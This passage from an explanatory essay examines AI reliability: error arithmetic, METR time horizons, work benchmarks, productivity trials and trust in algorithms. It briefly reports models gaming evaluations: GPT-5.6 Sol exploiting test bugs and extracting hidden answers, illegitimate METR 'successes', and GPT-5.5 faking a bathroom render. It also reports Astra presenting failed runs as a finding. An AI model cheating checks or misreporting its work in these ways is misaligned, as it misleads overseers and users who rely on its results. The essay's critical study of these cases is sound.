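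A better sign came on the same day as Alpöge's announcement. The mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who had attempted to prove the same hypothesis without AI. About eight hours later, Torres reports, Vakil added that several people had found problems in it with the help of AI models. The draft was in ordinary mathematical prose, with no Lean version to check. Masullo has acknowledged problems in the draft. A model's criticism may be harder to judge in law, where two lawyers may disagree about whether it has found a flaw in a contract, than in mathematics, where experts can usually agree on whether a proof is missing a step.

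## Can models be right every time?

A model that helps to prove a theorem may miscount the mugs in a photograph, then count them correctly when someone asks again. The answer can change partly because the software usually picks each token at random, according to the probabilities the network has computed. A model can have high peak ability, which is what it can do on its best attempt, but low reliability, which is how often it is right on every attempt.

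If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then

chance that all k attempts succeed = p^k

chance that at least one succeeds = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that is right 99% of the time has about a 90% chance of getting ten attempts in a row right, but only a 37% chance of getting a hundred in a row right. A model that is right half the time has a 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and a 0.1% chance of succeeding in all ten. One success is enough for someone looking for a proof, who can throw the failures away, but someone who uses a model to run a payroll needs it to be right every month.

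### Humanity's First Exam

Most benchmarks test how hard a problem a model can solve. *Humanity's First Exam*, which Google DeepMind published in November 2026, tests how consistently models solve easy ones. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) began with social media posts that showed AI models making silly mistakes. They identified the basic skills involved, such as counting objects or following a formatting rule, and wrote new questions that each test one skill. One asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

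Each question had to be easy to explain and solvable without expertise, and a failure had to look absurd. At least one of five models current in May and June 2026, given four tries each, also had to fail it. The final exam has 136 families of questions, each with an original and three close variants.

*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that researchers put every question to 18 models six times, without web search or code. The main score counts a family of four questions only if a model answers each one correctly on four attempts, for 16 right answers in all. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, was right 97.8% of the time on a single attempt but got all 16 right in only 92.4% of families. Gemini 4 Carbon did so in 80.5%, Claude Fable 5.2 in 73.7% and the weakest model in 18.6%.

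*An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the top twelve models scored between 99.3% and 100% when one correct answer was enough. The exam has 136 families, so a score of 99.3% means missing just one. The leading models can therefore solve practically everything on the exam, but they lose points because they don't do it every time.

These scores don't measure how often a model gets an ordinary easy question wrong, because the researchers kept only questions that a model had already answered incorrectly. People who tried the questions averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, 7 points below Astra, even though the exam kept only original questions that at least three of four people had answered correctly. Single-attempt scores can't show whether people are more consistent than Astra, though a person who miscounts some mugs will usually get the number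 right on a second look.

Mistakes in interpreting images made up 73% of the wrong answers, partly because 316 of the 544 questions include an image (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). Even so, models must have gone wrong at least about twice as often on questions with images as on text-only questions. Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning helped much less with visual mistakes than with those involving text and symbols, so more test-time compute can't be relied on to fix visual mistakes.

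### Answers that change from day to day

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact tested how consistently chatbots answer questions that people might ask them. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, it asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. It then scored the answers to 22 of the questions by hand, on subjects including voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

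Many of the answers were accurate throughout. In a handful of cases a chatbot clearly gave different answers over time, and one abandoned a coherent answer. Twenty-two questions are too few to estimate a general failure rate. Changed answers are also harder to interpret here than in DeepMind's exam, because a chatbot that searches the web may find different pages on different days, and sometimes the facts have changed.

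Consistency is of little use if the answers are wrong. Full Fact also found chatbots presenting old figures as current, and rules for one part of the UK as if they applied to all of it. A chatbot could make the second mistake every day for ten weeks and still be perfectly consistent. Developers can make a model's answers much more repeatable by setting the software to always pick the most probable token, but if the most probable answer is wrong, the user will get the wrong answer every time.

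### LeCun's argument that errors compound

LeCun has used much the same arithmetic to argue that language models can't be trusted with long answers. Suppose each token has a chance e of taking the answer off course, so that it can no longer be correct. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

(1 − e)^n

If e is 0.001, the chance of success is 37% for a 1,000-token answer and about 1 in 22,000 for a 10,000-token answer. Better training would lower e, but cutting it to a tenth would only allow answers to be ten times as long before the chance of success fell to 37% again. LeCun concludes that the problem can't be fixed without a major change to the design.

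The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that errors are independent and that the model can never recover from one.

Errors often cluster because one leads to others. With e at 0.001, a 1,000-token answer contains one error on average, but if errors come in groups of ten, about 90% of answers contain none. If errors are independent, concentrating the risk in a few hard tokens makes little difference. Ten tokens with a 10% risk each, and no risk elsewhere, give a 35% chance of success, close to LeCun's figure. Whole answers show the same clustering. Astra was right 97.8% of the time on DeepMind's exam. If its errors were independent, it would have completed about 70% of families. It completed 92.4%, so its errors must be concentrated in a small number of families.

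The assumption that errors are final is weaker still. A model that writes out its working can notice a mistake and go back, and one that runs its code can read the error message. If it catches and repairs a share r of its errors, the formula becomes

(1 − e × (1 − r))^n

If the chance of an error at each token, e, is 0.001 and the model repairs nine in ten errors, a 1,000-token answer is correct 90% of the time instead of 37%. Reinforcement learning encourages such repairs because it rewards a correct final answer regardless of the mistakes along the way. But in the HalluHard conversations, models sometimes repeated their errors instead of repairing them.

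The part of LeCun's argument that still holds is that longer tasks require a lower rate of unrepaired errors. To have even odds of finishing the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, a system can make only about one unrepaired error per 1.5 million moves on average. GPT-4.1-mini met that standard, so it can be met, at least when people have divided up the work. Researchers can measure whether models also meet the requirement on longer and more varied tasks.

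### How METR measures the length of tasks

METR, the research group that tests what AI agents can do, has the best-known measurements. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays experts to carry out tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and uses the average time of those who succeed as the length of each task. An AI agent then attempts every task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

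chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/T)^b)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, T is the 50% time horizon, meaning the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon comes from the same curve and equals T divided by 4^(1/b). Both horizons are measured in the time a person would take, not the time the agent takes, and agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

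The GPT-5 figures below come from *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). The rest come from *METR Benchmarking* by Metavert, which took them from METR's data file in October 2026.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.3 hours | 25 minutes | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 5.4 |
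| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 6.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | April 2026 | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 5.6 |

Between GPT-5 and Mythos Preview, the 50% horizon grew by a factor of 7.6 and the 80% horizon by a factor of 7.4. The close match is partly luck, because GPT-5's figures come from an earlier version of the test and the uncertainty is large (8.5 to 55 hours for Mythos Preview's 50% horizon). But METR also finds that the two horizons follow very similar trends. If reliability had stalled while peak ability rose, the 80% horizon would have grown more slowly than the 50% horizon.

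METR's current fit has the 50% horizon doubling about every 129 days. At that rate, a ratio of 5.6 between the 50% and 80% horizons means the 80% horizon reaches a given length about ten or eleven months after the 50% horizon does.

The ratios also roughly test LeCun's formula. If an agent had the same small chance of a fatal error in every minute's worth of work, its 50% horizon would be 3.1 times its 80% horizon. Every ratio in the table is higher than that, so success declines more gradually with length than the formula predicts, probably because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

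Most businesses would want a success rate above 80%. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. It expects the 99% horizon to follow a similar trend. Extending the fitted curve for Mythos Preview gives a 99% horizon of three or four minutes, compared with 17.4 hours at 50%. This goes well beyond what the test can support, but it gives an idea of how much ability a user gives up by insisting on near-certainty.

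### How far to trust the time horizons

METR warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean a model can do a day of professional work. METR's human experts start each task without background, as a new employee would, and someone familiar with the project might need much less time. The tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests.

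The exact time horizons are less certain than their rate of growth. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The recent growth in the 80% horizon, from 25 minutes to about three hours, falls mostly in the harder range, so the similar difficulty of shorter tasks is unlikely to explain it.

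METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, since only five of the 228 tasks take people that long. In June 2026, METR tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still couldn't put an upper limit on the model's ability (METR, 2026). Yet Mythos 5 occasionally misread detailed instructions, which matters more to reliability than to peak performance.

Cheating is a more serious problem. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model exploited bugs in the test environment, and on one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Its 50% horizon is 11.3 hours if METR counts those attempts as failures, 71 hours if it excludes them, and over 270 hours if it counts them as successes. METR doesn't consider any of these estimates robust.

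*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a new set of tests that METR published in November, with much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks they can finish is still doubling about every 3.6 months. On checkable software tasks, at least, there is no sign of a length at which errors accumulate faster than models can correct them.

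### What repetition, voting and checking can buy

The simplest remedy for a model's errors is to ask the same question several times and take the most common answer. If a reliable check exists, the system can instead keep trying until an answer passes. Suppose a question has one right answer and one wrong one, and the attempts are independent. Five attempts then give these results.

| Chance that one attempt is right | All five right | Majority right | At least one right |
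|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1% | 32% | 92% |
| 60% | 8% | 68% | 99% |
| 90% | 59% | 99% | over 99.9% |

Voting among a model's answers makes a good model very good, but it makes a model that is usually wrong slightly worse. A perfect checker, such as Lean in mathematics, helps far more because only one of the model's attempts has to succeed.

Real errors aren't independent, however. This makes models' success rates higher than LeCun's formula predicts, but it also makes repeated attempts less useful. Suppose that on tasks of about two hours, GPT-5 succeeds half the time on the third where its results were mixed. Its overall success rate is then 50%. If its errors were independent, five attempts and a perfect checker would raise that to 97%. Instead it would reach only about 66%, because more attempts don't help with the tasks it always fails. Voting would leave the rate at 50%.

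Most checkers are imperfect too. If a model is right 90% of the time, and a reviewer passes every right answer and a fifth of the wrong ones, 97.8% of the answers that pass will be right. A second, equally accurate reviewer whose mistakes are independent of the first's would raise this to 99.6%. A copy of the first reviewer may miss the same errors and add nothing, which is a reason to have a different company's model, or a person, do the checking.

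Repeated attempts can mislead the user when a model can fool the checker. If it solves a hard task legitimately in 1% of attempts and cheats the test in another 1%, it will eventually pass, but half of its passes will be fake. METR found a similar problem without deliberately repeating attempts. According to Metavert, human reviewers judged that at least 16% of the runs scored as successes on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate. Retrying also doesn't help once a mistake has caused harm, as when an agent emails the wrong client.

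When success is a matter of judgment, there may be no way to check a model's work except to have an expert review it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two such tasks from METR's November tests. In one, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In the other, they designed new tests of AI, and METR's own researchers judged none of them useful. A model could easily have produced another hundred designs, but the researchers would have had to read them all to find out whether any were useful.

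## What errors cost in real work

A model may save an expert little time if she has to check everything it produces. The outcome depends on how long the checking takes, how often it turns up a mistake, and how much harm the remaining mistakes do:

expected time = review + (chance of a caught error × time to redo the task) + (chance of a missed error × its cost)

Suppose a bookkeeper needs 60 minutes to prepare a report. With a model, she spends 10 minutes reviewing its draft. In 20% of cases she finds an error and does the report herself. In another 2% she misses one, and dealing with the consequences takes the firm 1,000 minutes, or about two working days. The expected time is

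10 + 0.20 × 60 + 0.02 × 1,000 = 42 minutes

so the tool saves 18 minutes per report. If she misses errors in 4% of cases, the expected time is 62 minutes, and she would do better without the tool. Yet the share of drafts with no error has fallen only from 78% to 76%.

The break-even rate of missed errors depends heavily on what each one costs.

| Cost of a missed error | The tool saves time if missed errors stay below |
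|---|---|
| 100 minutes | 38% |
| 1,000 minutes | 3.8% |
| 10,000 minutes | 0.38% |

The same model can therefore save time on internal memos but lose it on tax returns. More careful review can help. At the 4% rate, if 20 minutes of review instead of 10 caught half of the missed errors, the expected time would fall from 62 minutes to about 53. If a missed error added only 100 minutes, the extra review would take more time than it saved.

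This calculation assumes that the bookkeeper makes no serious mistakes when she works alone. If she makes one in 2% of reports, working alone takes an average of 80 minutes once those mistakes are counted, and the tool is faster even with a 4% error rate. A model can also catch people's mistakes. In 2025 OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, compared clinicians with and without an AI system that checked their decisions, across 39,849 patient visits. Clinicians with the system made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. OpenAI has an interest in such results, but they show why a model's error rate means little unless it is compared with a person's.

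The calculation also assumes that the bookkeeper starts again whenever she catches an error. With a mistake in every draft, she would need 70 minutes per report if she redid each one from scratch, but only 30 if she could repair the draft in 20. So a model can halve the time a job takes even if it never finishes one on its own.

The most dangerous errors are the ones a reviewer has no reason to notice. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) gives the example of Anna, who moved out of her condo in August 2024 and asks whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. An AI agent correctly told her that either date would let her exclude up to $250,000 of profit from tax. But the rules require two years of residence in the five years before a sale, so she would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027. The agent didn't mention this deadline, and a reviewer who checked every sentence of its answer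 would have found nothing wrong.

Surge AI reports that the best model passed 10.8% of its attempts at the 50 assignments in this test, with a pass requiring at least 95% of the marks. Surge AI sells training data and tests to AI developers, so it benefits from showing that models still have much to learn.

### Epoch AI's own tasks

According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI tested whether six models could do its staff's work by giving them 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and roughly the information a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

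*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that Epoch AI would apply to an employee's work. But every output would have been rejected or sent back for revision if an employee had submitted it, and the requirements that models met may have been the easier ones, so the result doesn't mean Epoch AI could hand over 65% of its work.

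In one task, Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. This was worse than leaving the experiment unfinished, because a busy reader might have believed the finding. Fable's failure in a design task was easier to spot. It had many examples of Epoch AI's style, but it put so much into a chart that nothing in it was clear.

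In November, Epoch AI published results for six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two leaders on its capabilities index. The leading models did better at coding and data analysis than at work that required judgment. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met Epoch AI's standard for employees.

Eleven tasks from one research group are a small sample, and a single attempt can't show how reliable a model is. The test is also biased against the models. Epoch AI dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and its staff have now partly automated that step. If Epoch AI keeps removing tasks that models can do, the remaining tasks will always make models look unready, even as models take over more of the work.

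### Agents' Last Exam

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test, with 1,490 tasks in 55 fields such as engineering, finance and medicine. More than 250 experts contributed projects from their own work, many of which had taken them days or weeks. Most of the tasks are private so that developers can't train on them. An agent works on a virtual computer with the software a professional would use, and a program compares the agent's output with a hidden reference.

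Many tasks have a condition that the agent must meet to earn any credit. For example, if its instructions for a milling machine would cause a collision, it scores zero, however accurate the rest of the part would have been.

The first results, from June 2026, included these for GPT-5.5, the best performer overall. Some tasks belong to more than one group.

| Group | Tasks | Full credit | Average score |
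|---|---|---|---|
| Near-Term | 67 | 38.1% | 64.7% |
| Full-Spectrum | 55 | 22.7% | 36.0% |
| Last-Exam | 38 | 0.0% | 11.2% |

The same model and software had scored 82% on Terminal-Bench, a well-known test of command-line work. Sun and colleagues examined the failures of another model, Claude Opus 4.7, and attributed about three quarters of them to misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach. Agents often improvised a script instead of using the specialist program the task required. Retrying is unlikely to fix such failures, because the model lacks knowledge of what a professional would do.

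Scores have since risen. On a revised set of 122 public tasks, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* ranks Gemini 4 Carbon first, with full credit on 45.9% of tasks and an average score of 77.4%. GPT-6 Astra got full credit on 42.6%. Because the tasks changed, it is hard to say how much of the rise since June is progress.

Gemini's two figures imply that it earned about 58% of the available credit on the tasks it failed. That is close to Epoch AI's 65%, and neither figure shows how long a person would need to repair the rest. The model averaged only 77 minutes per task, so even a modest success rate could be valuable if someone could quickly pick out the good results. The benchmark uses a hidden reference to do this, but a firm has no finished work to compare against because that is what it needs the agent to produce.

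### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index, created by Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, tests AI agents on freelance projects that professionals have already completed. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's, and the agent succeeds if its work is at least as good. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the index has 240 projects in 23 fields, which in total took professionals over 6,000 hours and were worth more than $140,000. The median project took about 11.5 hours and was worth $200, according to Scale AI.

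The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the index came out in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports the most recent results, from July 2026, in which Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%. The rise is only partly due to the models. The new agents also had better software, including a second agent that criticised each draft as a demanding client would, and they could spend up to 24 hours on each project.

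Under the formula, the improvement turns a small loss of time into a small gain. Suppose a client spends half an hour checking a median project, catches every bad result, and hires a freelancer to start again whenever the agent fails. At a 2.5% success rate, the expected time is 11.7 hours, slightly more than the freelancer would need alone. At 15.8%, it is 10.2 hours, about 11% less than the freelancer would need.

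The result is less favourable when measured in money. The evaluators capped spending on Fable 5 at $150 per project. If every project had reached that cap, each acceptable result would have cost about $950, compared with an average project value of about $580. Actual spending was lower because the evaluators set the cap high enough for most projects to finish within it.

Assuming that the client can catch every bad result is optimistic. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opened and inspected project files, and tuned it to match human verdicts on earlier models. The judge then accepted 18.8% of Opus 4.8's projects, while people accepted only 8.3%, so at least 56% of the work it approved was unacceptable. In one project, GPT-5.5 supplied a good-looking picture of a redesigned bathroom made with an image generator, but the 3D model underneath was malformed. A judge had to open and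 inspect the 3D model to catch the fake.

The index's results are also a reason not to generalise from METR's time horizons, which come from software-related work. Agents' success rates were no lower on freelance projects that took professionals longer. Models could do some work in minutes that would take people hours, but they struggled to transcribe music or playtest a real-time game.

### Where the tests disagree, and what they leave out

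The best score on Agents' Last Exam is 45.9%, but on GDPx, another test of professional work, it is only 19.3%. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, criticise Agents' Last Exam for choosing its fields from an official list of occupations. They think a test of leading models should focus on work where those models could matter most, and their 206 tasks come from fields such as chip design, biology and law. Gemini 4 Carbon, the leader on Agents' Last Exam v1.1, comes fifth on GDPx with 10.9%. (The top two on GDPx, GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2, aren't on the v1.1 leaderboard. Their GDPx scores would have been higher without safety filters that blocked some tasks.)

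*JobBench* (2026) instead uses tasks that workers in 35 occupations say they would like to hand over. Its best result would be better evidence of whether AI could relieve people of tedious work than of how much of the economy it could automate. Because the choice of tasks affects what each benchmark measures, a firm would learn more by testing models on its own tasks, as Epoch AI did.

Together, the tests cover little of the economy. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* found that 29 benchmarks covered 208 of 923 occupations and 924 of 18,797 listed tasks. They covered 29 of 36 computing and mathematical occupations but only 12 of 89 in healthcare practice. Mercor sells expert work to AI developers, so it has a reason to point out such gaps. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, compared 43 benchmarks with 1,016 occupations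 and also called for wider coverage and more realistic tasks.

Benchmarks that need clear grading leave out some kinds of work altogether. Agents' Last Exam would reject a request to design a game with monsters, because no program can check the result, but accept a request to reproduce an existing game. Leaving out such work probably favours models, since Epoch AI found them weakest on open-ended tasks.

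These tests also measure agents that work alone, while most people work with a model and correct it. Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. It screened 22 ideas, chose a newsletter for equipment salespeople, and read the public agendas of 201 local governments for the first issues. He stopped it before launch because he worried that it would charge customers for a poor product. A test of full automation would record only a failure, but Mollick thought he could make a real attempt at the business with a few hours of human work a week.

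### METR's trials with software developers

Tests of people working with AI have their own difficulties, as METR found in an early 2025 study of 16 developers who had worked for years on large open-source projects. The developers listed 246 tasks they needed to do anyway, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

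The developers expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed the reduction had been 20%. They actually took 19% longer when they could use AI, with an uncertainty range of 2% to 39%. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. These are the review and redoing terms in the formula, and the developers seem not to have noticed how much time they added up to.

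The result was published in July 2025 and is now weak evidence about current models. The people studied also knew their code unusually well. The misjudgment is more likely to remain useful as a warning, because many productivity surveys ask people how much time they have saved.

METR began a larger trial in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Developers who had also taken part in the first trial needed an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones needed 4% less. Both estimates are consistent with no effect. METR thinks both understate the time saved, because by then many developers were refusing to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. The trial therefore probably missed the tasks where AI would have saved the most time, and METR decided to redesign the experiment.

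Other recent studies have found clearer gains. Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago reported in November 2025 that companies merged 39% more code changes after Cursor made its AI agent the default. He compared groups of companies over time rather than assigning the agent at random. More changes also don't necessarily mean more useful software. Still, METR's second trial points in the same direction. Between early 2025 and early 2026, the most likely effect of AI on experienced programmers changed from a loss to a gain.

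### The claim that 95% of company pilots fail

In August 2025 *The GenAI Divide*, a report from MIT's NANDA project, became famous for its claim that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. News coverage often described this as a 95% failure rate for pilots, and some commentators linked the report to a fall in technology shares that month.

The report drew on interviews with people at 52 organisations, a survey of 153 senior leaders at four conferences, and a review of more than 300 publicly announced projects. It found that about 60% of organisations had looked into AI tools built for a specific task, 20% had reached a pilot, and 5% had put one into use with a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit.

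The 95% therefore includes organisations that never tried a pilot. Of those that did, one in four succeeded by the report's figures, which is still a low rate but five times the one in the headlines. The report counted general chatbots such as ChatGPT separately, and about 40% of organisations had deployed them. It also found that employees at over 90% of the companies regularly used personal AI tools for work, and any time they saved wouldn't appear in the results of an official pilot.

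The report also defined success loosely. In one place it relied on users or executives remarking on an effect, and in another it mentioned measurable targets and a return assessed six months after the pilot. A firm that hadn't measured its return could count as having none. The sample was also small. If the 5% came from the 52 organisations interviewed, it represents two or three of them. The report called its figures only "directionally accurate".

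NANDA had an interest in the conclusion, too. It develops infrastructure for networks of AI agents, and the report recommended agents that can remember and learn. The diagnosis may still be right. Users complained that the tools didn't retain feedback or adapt to how they worked, and Patel had made the same complaint about his podcast work. But when the Wharton School asked senior managers a similar question a few months later, about three quarters reported a positive return from generative AI. Managers may overstate the returns on projects they approved, so this figure could be too high, and NANDA's is too low to describe pilots, so neither survey supports a precise failure rate.

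### Klarna and its human agents

People often cite Klarna, a Swedish payments company, as a firm that replaced its staff with AI and regretted it. In February 2024 Klarna announced that an assistant built with OpenAI had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two thirds of the company's customer service chats. Klarna said the assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents, matched human agents on customer satisfaction, and cut the average time to resolve a problem from 11 minutes to under two.

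In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost and that this had lowered quality. Klarna began recruiting people to work remotely on flexible terms, so that customers could always reach a human. It kept its AI assistant, though, and in November 2025 said that the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents, up from 700, and had saved the company $60 million.

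Klarna had therefore gone too far with automation in some cases and then corrected this. In terms of the formula, the assistant could save time on simple questions about refunds, but mishandling a dispute could lose the company a customer. All the figures come from Klarna, which was preparing to sell shares for part of this period and had reasons to look both efficient and attentive to customers. It hasn't published enough to show how often the assistant made mistakes or how much they cost.

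There is better evidence for using AI to assist workers than to replace them. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied over 5,000 customer service agents at a software company that gradually introduced an AI assistant to suggest replies. Agents with access resolved 15% more problems per hour on average, and the least experienced gained the most. Agents reviewed each suggestion before a customer saw it, as part of their job.

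### Model errors or slow reorganisation

Figures on how many firms use AI vary widely because surveys count different things. The US Census Bureau found that about 18% of American firms used it in some business function around the end of 2025. Weighted by number of employees, the share was about 32%, since large firms use AI more. Eurostat found that 20% of EU businesses with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier. McKinsey reported 88% in late 2025, but it surveyed managers around the world and counted regular use anywhere in their organisation. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily use by individuals has more than doubled.

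Returns have come more slowly than adoption. In a survey of almost 6,000 executives in four countries, published in early 2026, around 70% said their firms used AI, but over 80% of firms reported no effect on either employment or productivity in the previous three years.

Hong and colleagues suggest that model errors explain the delay. If an agent's work meets 65% of the requirements, someone still has to find and fix the rest, so most of the gain will come only when the agent meets them all. Their chart-making task fits this account, because Epoch AI began to automate it as soon as the output was good enough. Programming fits too, because tests catch many errors with little effort, and firms adopted coding agents quickly once the models improved.

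Narayanan and Kapoor put more weight on the time organisations need to change. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity. Factories that merely replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came decades later, after owners had rearranged their buildings and retrained their workers to use a separate motor for each machine. On this view, returns would lag even if models stopped making mistakes.

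A trial published in 2026 directly supports this second explanation. Hyunjin Kim and colleagues showed some of 515 start-ups how other companies had reorganised their work around AI. Those start-ups found 44% more uses for AI and earned about 1.9 times as much revenue as the rest. All of them could buy the same models, so error rates can't explain the gap. But start-ups have few old routines to replace, so a large bank couldn't reorganise as easily.

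People also appear to be reorganizing work around AI. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found that clients were combining tasks in new ways and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more work. OpenAI and Upwork both profit from that trend.

Errors seem to explain better than slow reorganisation why firms rarely let agents work unsupervised. Reorganisation would not have fixed Astra's faulty experiment, though an automatic check for empty answers might have caught it. Slow reorganisation better explains why the time people save seldom shows up in a firm's accounts. At a 2% rate of missed errors, the bookkeeper saves 30% of the time on each report. If reports take up a tenth of her 40-hour week, she saves a little over an hour a week, and the firm gains nothing from it until it gives her something else to do.

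## How people judge AI after seeing it fail

A bookkeeper who catches a mistake in a model's report should compare the model's error rate with her own before deciding whether to keep using it. Experiments suggest that many people don't make this comparison. They tend to trust a machine more than a person until they see it make mistakes, and then they lose confidence in it faster than they would in a person.

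### Trust before and after an error

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to predict how well business students had done, based on their application files. Participants chose whether to rely on their own predictions or a statistical model's, and could earn a dollar for each prediction within five percentile points of the truth. Before choosing, some practised on 15 students and saw how far off their own predictions were. Others saw how far off the model's predictions were, saw both, or saw neither.

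The model was more accurate than people in all five experiments, with 2,367 participants in total. Yet people who had seen its results were less likely to bet on it. Of those who saw both the model's results and a person's, 83% saw the model do better, and even they chose it less often than people who hadn't seen it perform.

In the first experiment, average confidence in the model was 3.04 out of 5 among people who had seen no results and 2.49 among those who had seen the model's results. Average confidence in their own predictions was 2.70 among people who had not practiced and 2.47 among those who had. The second difference could be due to chance, even though people made larger errors than the model.

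The effect, converted from the published test statistics into a correlation, was 0.38 in the first experiment but only 0.12 and 0.15 in two experiments on airline passenger numbers, where the model made about half as much error as people. People might therefore be more willing to accept a model's mistakes if it is much more accurate than they are, though the different task and participants in these experiments could also explain the smaller effect.

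Unrealistic expectations may be part of the cause. In one of the airline experiments, participants had to rank the 50 American states by passenger numbers. People who had seen no results expected the model to get 30 of the 50 ranks exactly right, but it got six. Those who had seen its results still expected 15.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite preference among people who had not seen errors. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received advice and guessed again. Everyone was told 163 pounds, one pound below the truth, but some thought the figure came from an algorithm and others thought it came from people. The researchers measured how far each person moved:

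weight on advice = (second guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

The average was 0.45 for the algorithm and 0.30 for people, a small to moderate effect (d = 0.42). Someone who first guessed 183 pounds would revise the guess to 174 on the algorithm's advice and to 177 on other people's.

The two studies are compatible. Logg and colleagues point out that people in Dietvorst's experiments who had seen no results also chose the model more often than they chose a person. But the preference for algorithms weakened when people had to choose between an algorithm and their own judgment. National security professionals relied on algorithms less than lay people did, which made their estimates less accurate.

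People are probably more forgiving of chatbots than of these algorithms, for two reasons. Users often never learn that an answer was wrong, so their initial trust may last. They can also rewrite the answer, and Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly.

### Warnings, explanations and knowledge of AI

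Sunnie Kim and colleagues tested how the wording of an AI answer affects trust. In a 2024 experiment, 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from an AI search engine. When the engine began its answers with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance.

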